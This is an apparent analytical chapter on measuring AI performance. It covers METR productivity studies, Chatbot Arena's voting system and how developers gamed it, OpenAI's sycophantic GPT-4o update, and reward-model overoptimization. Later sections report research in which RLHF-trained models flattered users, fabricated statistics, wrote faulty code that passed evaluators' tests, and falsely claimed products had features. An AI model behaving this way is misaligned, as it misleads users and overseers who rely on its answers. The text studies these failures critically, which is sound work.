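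Two reasonable ways of correcting the survey's median of 3 give different answers. In the first trial, the developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 3 by that factor gives 2. Alternatively, being three times as fast means taking 67% less time, and subtracting the trial's 39-point error leaves 28% less time, or 1.4 times as fast. Both assume that a mistake made by 16 people using early-2025 tools applies to a much more varied group using better ones.

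The second trial can't settle the question either. METR believes AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants and regards its data as very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The true gain probably lies between the trial's estimate, a time saving of a few per cent, and the survey's, a threefold increase in speed.

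### Experiments and records since the trial

METR listed six ways to continue the research. One was to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people would accept limits on their AI use. Another was to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the experiment would be worse at detecting an effect. METR also proposed giving everyone the same task, asking better survey questions, studying records of real work, and testing what agents can do alone.

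METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot in which all participants used AI and had eight hours to make the same program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

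This design gives developers much less reason to refuse, and the program's running time is an objective measure of success. But the design measures only one model's advantage over another, not how much either helps compared with no AI, and a result from one task may not apply to others. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports.

Studies based on records of real work don't need a control condition, but their results depend heavily on what researchers count. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, researchers at MIT and the Wharton School studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI agents working alongside them increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar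 pattern across 718 firms. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so the gains did not fully carry through to software output.

Counts of AI use are even easier to inflate. The Next Web reported that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of employees' AI use because employees were running agents excessively to climb it.

Kwa (2026) tried to infer productivity from code output at Anthropic, where each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of

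U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is 2.8. Kwa's best guess is lower, at about 2.5, because AI may write wordier code or code that nobody much needs. Others at METR disagree with the estimate. It is also sensitive to β, which Kwa chose partly by asking people what seemed reasonable. If β were 0.3, U would be 1.9, and if it were 0.7, U would be 4.3.

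METR then examined Anthropic from the inside. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for a company. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

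Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

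## Ranking chatbots by public vote

METR asked for people's opinions because it could no longer run the trial it wanted, whereas the researchers who built Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots, chose opinions as their measure from the start. Visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and their votes determine a public leaderboard. The site later became LMArena and then, in 2026, Arena, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*. AI developers advertise their positions on the leaderboard, so they have a reason to build models that voters like.

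### Why votes replaced fixed questions

The founders, mostly at UC Berkeley, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) why they ranked chatbots by public vote. Fixed sets of questions leak into training data over time. They also tend to have short, definite answers, unlike the conversations people have with chatbots. And for many requests, such as a poem or a travel plan, nobody can write an answer key.

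On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of marks because a large crowd would not share a marking standard. Ofqual had a similar reason for asking teachers to rank their pupils. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

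Comparisons also protect the ranking from the kind of inflation that affected English exam grades. If every voter becomes more generous, no model gains on any other. The same is true if voters become stricter, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues they have. But a rating based only on comparisons can't show whether even the top model is good enough for a particular job.

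### From votes to ratings

A model's percentage of wins would be a poor rating, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each chatbot a strength, a for model A and b for model B, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they have in common. For the leaderboard, Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which

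P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of its battles, and one with a lead of 20 points should win 53%. A model can therefore be several places higher on the leaderboard while most visitors would struggle to notice the difference.

The formula assumes that a model's strength relative to the others stays the same whatever people ask. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Arena stopped showing many older models during that period. A model that left early keeps a rating based on the earlier mix of prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models whose strengths varied by task. Removing one model halfway through, as the tasks were changing, altered the final order of the four.

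### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, cited an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public release soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the model on Arena.

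Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In these, it consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operators then entered the public version, which ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

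Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to people, and that they were changing their rules. Meta described the model as a version optimised for chat, one of several variants it had tried. A few weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted by Willison).

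The same public judged both versions on the same site, so the drop is good evidence that tuning for voters can greatly raise a model's rank. It doesn't show that the experimental version was worse at anything else. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* reports that the public version ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on Epoch's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By that measure it was fairly strong, but not close to second best.

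### Choosing the best of 27

Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on Arena shortly before the Llama 4 launch. Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had tested none. The developers could see each variant's score, release the one they preferred and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

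Choosing the highest-rated variant raises the rating even if the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus noise, because it is based on a limited number of votes. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest-rated of two equally good variants will on average score 0.56 standard errors above its true rating, the highest of ten 1.5, and the highest of 27 about 2.0.

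The number of points this adds depends on the number of votes. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents and has no ties, the standard error is roughly

347 / √N

rating points, where N is the number of votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The best of 27 equal variants would therefore appear about 22 points too strong after 1,000 votes each, or 13 points after 3,000.

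Singh and colleagues tested the effect on Arena itself by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The gap was indeed about what two sets of 1,000 votes would produce by chance, but a developer who can keep the higher score still benefits from that noise.

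Arena had the better argument about the size of the benefit. It calculated that a developer would gain about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives 14, and ties would reduce that a little. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* produced a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, while the summary at the start of the same section gives about 100 points from 10. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulation assumes variants differ, and that this assumption did not come from Arena data.

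Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference between the versions. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the version people like best. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators wrote that they welcome private testing if it leads to models that suit the tastes of millions of people.

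This is a reasonable defence if the goal is to learn which chatbot people enjoy, but it is weaker if the aim is to find the most capable one. A developer who tests many variants will tend to pick one whose style appeals to voters, and more votes will not correct that. The operators also said that they publish scores only for models that developers release. Willison found this response disappointing because it did not address the paper's point that a developer can look at 27 scores before deciding which model to release.

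### Who gets the prompts

Arena's prompts and votes are also useful for training, and some developers received far more of them than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Developers who host their own models see every prompt Arena sends to those models, but developers who rely on another host could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

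Arena replied that open models had a 40.9% share, not 8.8%. The two figures differ mostly because of definitions. The paper gives 8.9% as the share of fully open-source models alone, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena did not deny showing some models more often, but said it favoured the best ones, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

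To measure how useful Arena data are, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training data from Arena (%) | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B (%) | MMLU score (%) |
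|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly, which suggests that the model had learned to do well on Arena's kind of prompt without becoming generally more capable. But as Arena pointed out, a language model chose the winners in this experiment, so the result is not direct evidence about human voters. MMLU is also a limited check, because a model learns most of its factual knowledge before this stage of training. A test of reasoning or writing on unrelated prompts would have been more informative.

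Some prompts on Arena recur, so developers can partly train for it as they would for a fixed test, even though its prompts change constantly. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the next month's.

### Rules after the criticism

Arena changed several rules, and its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current ones. A developer who wants a model scored on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule addresses what happened with Maverick. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

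If a developer tested a model anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. These new votes are a good way to correct for luck, because the developer did not use them to choose the model. But the correction is slow if Arena adds them to the old votes. A score that was 13 points too high after 3,000 test votes would still be about 8 points too high after another 2,000 votes.

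Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, but Arena did neither. Its rules still let developers test several variants, withdraw an unreleased model and receive its results privately. Arena also gives developers conversation data from these tests to help improve their models. Once a test has started, Arena refuses to stop it only if the model is public.

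### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, asked why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. It suspected that voters were responding to the look of the answers as well as their content. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group, reports that the ranking changed when it adjusted for answer length and formatting such as headings, lists and bold text.

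This method, style control, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − gd))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and g is the effect of that difference on voters. Each feature of style has its own d and g. The regression can separate g from the models' strengths because each model's answers vary in length. For length, g is positive if models win more often against the same opponents when their answers are longer.

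For example, suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time, an advantage worth 70 points on the rating scale. If model A always writes the longer answer and beats model B 64% of the time, its ordinary lead is 100 points, but its style-controlled lead is 30. The formula predicts that A would win 54% of the time if the answers were of equal length.

Style control corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. The first version covered length and formatting. The operators later added emotional tone and emojis, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. This lowered the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Voters may also prefer an answer that sounds more confident or agrees with them. These qualities are harder to measure, and a developer can still gain from them after Arena has corrected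 for length. Training a model on users' approval can reward the same qualities.

The correction can also remove too much. An answer may be longer because it covers something the other one missed. The regression treats this extra length the same as padding, so it lowers the scores of thorough models. Arena acknowledges the same problem with tone, since cheerful answers may also be better ones. Separating the effect of length from that of content would take an experiment, such as showing voters the same content at different lengths.

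In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers and experts to compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, which is the opposite of what an evaluator who cares most about accuracy would want.

### Checking voters against experts

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having graduate students at Berkeley judge battles that visitors had already voted on, without knowing which model had written which answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. One set of 160 battles was between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and another was between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

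The visitors agreed with the students in 73% to 83% of cases, and the students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in every battle. Against Llama 2, visitors preferred it 81.2% of the time and one of the students 89.4%. Two people who chose independently at those rates, without reading the answers, would agree about 75% of the time, and the actual agreement was 72.8%. In the other three comparisons between visitors and students, agreement was 5 to 12 points higher than independent choices would produce. This calculation treats every verdict as a win or a loss, and allowing for ties would make the visitors look somewhat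 better. Even so, a single vote is weak evidence of which answer an expert would prefer.

A ranking based on thousands of votes can still be right when some voters are careless. If 70% of careful readers prefer model A and a fifth of voters click at random, A will still win 66% of the votes. Random errors shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order. The Berkeley data fit this pattern, since visitors and students all preferred GPT-4 Turbo overall, but its win rate was 6 to 13 points lower among visitors. Errors that voters share, such as a liking for long answers, can change the order.

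Deliberate manipulation would not cancel out either. Chiang and colleagues designed a statistical check for unusual voters and tried it on 25 people who had typed nonsense or sent "hi" a hundred times. At its stricter setting, the check caught 13 of them and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users. Someone who wrote sensible prompts but favoured one company's models would presumably be harder to catch.

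The choice of prompts also affects what the votes can measure. In another test, Chiang and colleagues used a language model as the judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of battles about programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those about film recommendations. When both models can do what the visitor asks, voters have little to compare except style. They also can't easily check a long legal document or a large program. The founders expected their users to be mainly enthusiasts and researchers, and said that the votes measured helpfulness, not safety.

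Arena's votes are good evidence of which chatbot its visitors prefer for fairly short conversations, especially when the gap in ratings is large. They cover requests that no answer key could, and a developer can't simply memorise the answers. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, particularly when a visitor doesn't already know the answer. The overall ranking may also be a poor guide for any one person, since rankings based on individual users' votes differ widely from it.

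### A company that ranks its customers

Arena began as a university project and became a company in 2025. CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* reports that Arena raised $100 million that May in a round led by the venture capital firm a16z and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. It raised another $150 million in January 2026. In October it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

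Arena's public site is free, and the company earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, a service it launched in September 2025. In its January announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it works with. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026.

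Arena depends on income from companies whose products it ranks, and it earns more when they test more. A customer that disliked its ranking could go to a competitor. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that anyone has changed a score for money. When Arena first took venture funding, it promised that it would always be neutral. It publishes its ranking code, a log of changes to its method and a portion of its votes, so outsiders can check some of its work. They can't check the private tests, because Arena gives those results only to the developer.

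In October 2026 Arena added an alignment ranking based on problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims of finished work. OpenAI's models led the preliminary results, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*. A user who believes a false claim that a task is finished has no reason to mark the model down, so such a ranking needs a way to check the work besides asking whether the user was satisfied.

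## An update to GPT-4o that users liked and testers doubted

In April 2025 OpenAI relied on its users' approval both to train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and to decide whether to release it. Some of the company's expert testers had doubts, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after the launch was complete because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

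This behaviour is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model may accept a user's factual mistake, praise a poor business plan or encourage a rash decision. Approval is the proxy for the actual goal, which is an answer that is true and useful to the user.

### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI described its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

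The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered it useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

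OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how the model behaved without the thumbs data. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said more simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Good results and a bad feeling

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of problems in areas such as maths, coding and chat. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The model's results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it.

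Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article in The New York Times. They report that engineers had built many candidate versions and used intelligence and safety scores to choose a handful for the A/B test. A version called HH did best. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

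OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to each new version, in what it called "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

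Managers can test a complaint about excessive validation, whereas they can do little with vague unease. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

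OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' opinions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

### Precise counts of opinions

OpenAI described the decision as a choice between good test results and "subjective flags", but the A/B results were also subjective. Each thumbs-up recorded one person's opinion of an answer, and only the counting was objective. The testers' warning was an opinion with no number attached, and OpenAI trusted the A/B results over it.

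A larger A/B test would not have helped. Suppose 70% of ratings are positive for the old version and 72% for the new one, with 100,000 ratings of each. The standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so the improvement in ratings is almost certainly real. But if flattery added three points and worse answers took away one, the ratings would rise by the same two points as if the answers had improved.

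An average rating can also hide serious harm to a few people. After a later model came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to noticeably change the average even if the update harmed all of them.

The testers knew the Model Spec well, had experience with earlier versions and spent a long time with each new one, so they could object to an answer that they might have enjoyed as users.

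### The complaints and the withdrawal

Complaints came quickly once everyone had the update. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

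OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may differ from the people in the A/B test, so the complaints don't establish that most users disliked the update. The testers were right by the standard of the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy whether or not users enjoy it.

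The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, it could show only whether people liked HH more than a model that already flattered them.

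The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was online for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over months. The count also doesn't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

### Warnings that prove false

OpenAI had a reason to write about the testers' warning because overruling it led to a public failure. The public would probably never have heard of their doubts if the update had turned out well, and nobody would have found out how users at large would react if OpenAI had listened to the testers. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble.

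The missing figure affects how much weight such warnings deserve. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so only about 23% of their objections would be correct, even though they would catch most of the faults.

Acting on every objection could still make sense. In this example, it would delay 27 sound updates to stop 8 faulty ones, which is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than about 3.4 times as much damage as delaying a sound one. A company can also reduce the harm from false alarms by delaying only long enough to investigate. For example, OpenAI could have given HH a set of questions in which the user states a factual mistake, and counted how often the model agreed. That test would have had an answer key, though it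 would have missed flattery about matters of opinion.

### How far training can push a reward model

Developers were training models on human approval long before the April update. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can rate far more answers than people could.

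RLHF can fail because the reward model predicts people's approval badly or because people approve of bad answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the first kind of failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels. They then selected answers that a small model scored highly, or trained a model to produce such answers, and checked how the gold model scored them.

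One of their methods was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that true quality, as measured by the gold model, followed the formula

R = d(a − bd)

Here R is the improvement over the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the selected answers differ from what the starting model would normally produce. For best-of-n selection the divergence is

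KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so d grows as the reward model has more answers to choose from.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, R is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the selection has produced no net improvement. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would not know when to stop.

These values of a and b are illustrative. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question, whereas Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000, or d of about 3.2. With a poorer reward model, quality would peak much sooner. If b were 0.25, it would peak at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues found a similar formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b log d), with different constants.

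The decline also shows that the regressional effect was not the only cause, since ordinary random noise in the reward model's scores would shrink the gains but never make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more preference data generally gave better results.

Gao's team used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found related patterns elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a chatbot on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, the paper found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

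Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion in the 2022 study. They asked how far a developer can safely push a reward model trained on M comparisons, and found that the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks making the answers worse. Extra data also helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the limit on improvement by just 41%.

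These experiments treat the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so they can't test whether people approve of the wrong things. GPT-4o's sycophancy was at least partly that kind of failure. Real users in the A/B test liked HH, so even a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have rewarded flattery.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on approval makes people worse at spotting its errors. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

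For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, imitating how evaluators had checked code in a pilot study. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

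| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after RLHF than before. With the first reward model, evaluators' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Evaluators used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they had not put in less effort.

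The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. One model made up statistics to support its choice, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. In the programming task, the trained model's faulty code was harder to read and sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models misled people far less often.

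The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. The programming result also comes from training on easy tests, not on approval. And the models had only about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. But the experiment shows that training can make people less accurate judges of a model by changing the answers they see, even when the people themselves haven't changed. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers themselves could be misled in the same way.

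### Agreement in later models

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small Llama models acting as shopping assistants. After RLHF for user satisfaction, one model claimed far more often that a product had a feature the customer wanted. Such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% of cases when the model had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed that the feature was missing. The researchers also measured the model's own estimates of what was true, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it.

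*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 widely used models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

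In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one designed not to be. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. The experiment measured intentions, not what people went on to do, and some participants may have been in the right. Even so, a developer who relied on users' ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version.

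*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and a reward model always scores those answers slightly higher than corrections. If the reward model is used to pick the best of ten answers, the chosen answer will agree with the mistake whenever at least one of the ten does, which happens 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

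Real reward models are less consistent than this. Shapira and colleagues took questions that contained a user's mistake and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. RLHF can therefore also teach a model to correct people, depending on what the raters preferred.

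Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias will be strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that confirm it. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up data come from users rating answers to their own questions. If Shapira and colleagues are right, OpenAI could reduce sycophancy by giving more weight to independent raters. They also propose reducing the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, but this requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

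### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or flaws in personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. But it did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a launch.

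Some evidence suggests that later models were better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it could still miss harmful patterns in long conversations. These improvements may have come from changes in training or from the new tests, so they don't show whether OpenAI now acts on testers' doubts when its metrics look good.

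OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. Some complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done best.

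## Language models as judges of work that has no answer key

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's output. Developers can use one to grade thousands of answers without relying on user ratings. They use judge models for essays, advice and business reports, for which nobody can write a complete answer key. They also use the grades as rewards in training, which can reinforce answers that the judge mistakenly rates highly.

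### Slow experts and cheap verdicts

Older programs graded open-ended text by counting the words and phrases it shared with a reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argues that this doesn't work for questions with many good answers. Two good travel plans, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common. The paper also argues that writing explicit marking rules for such questions is extremely hard.

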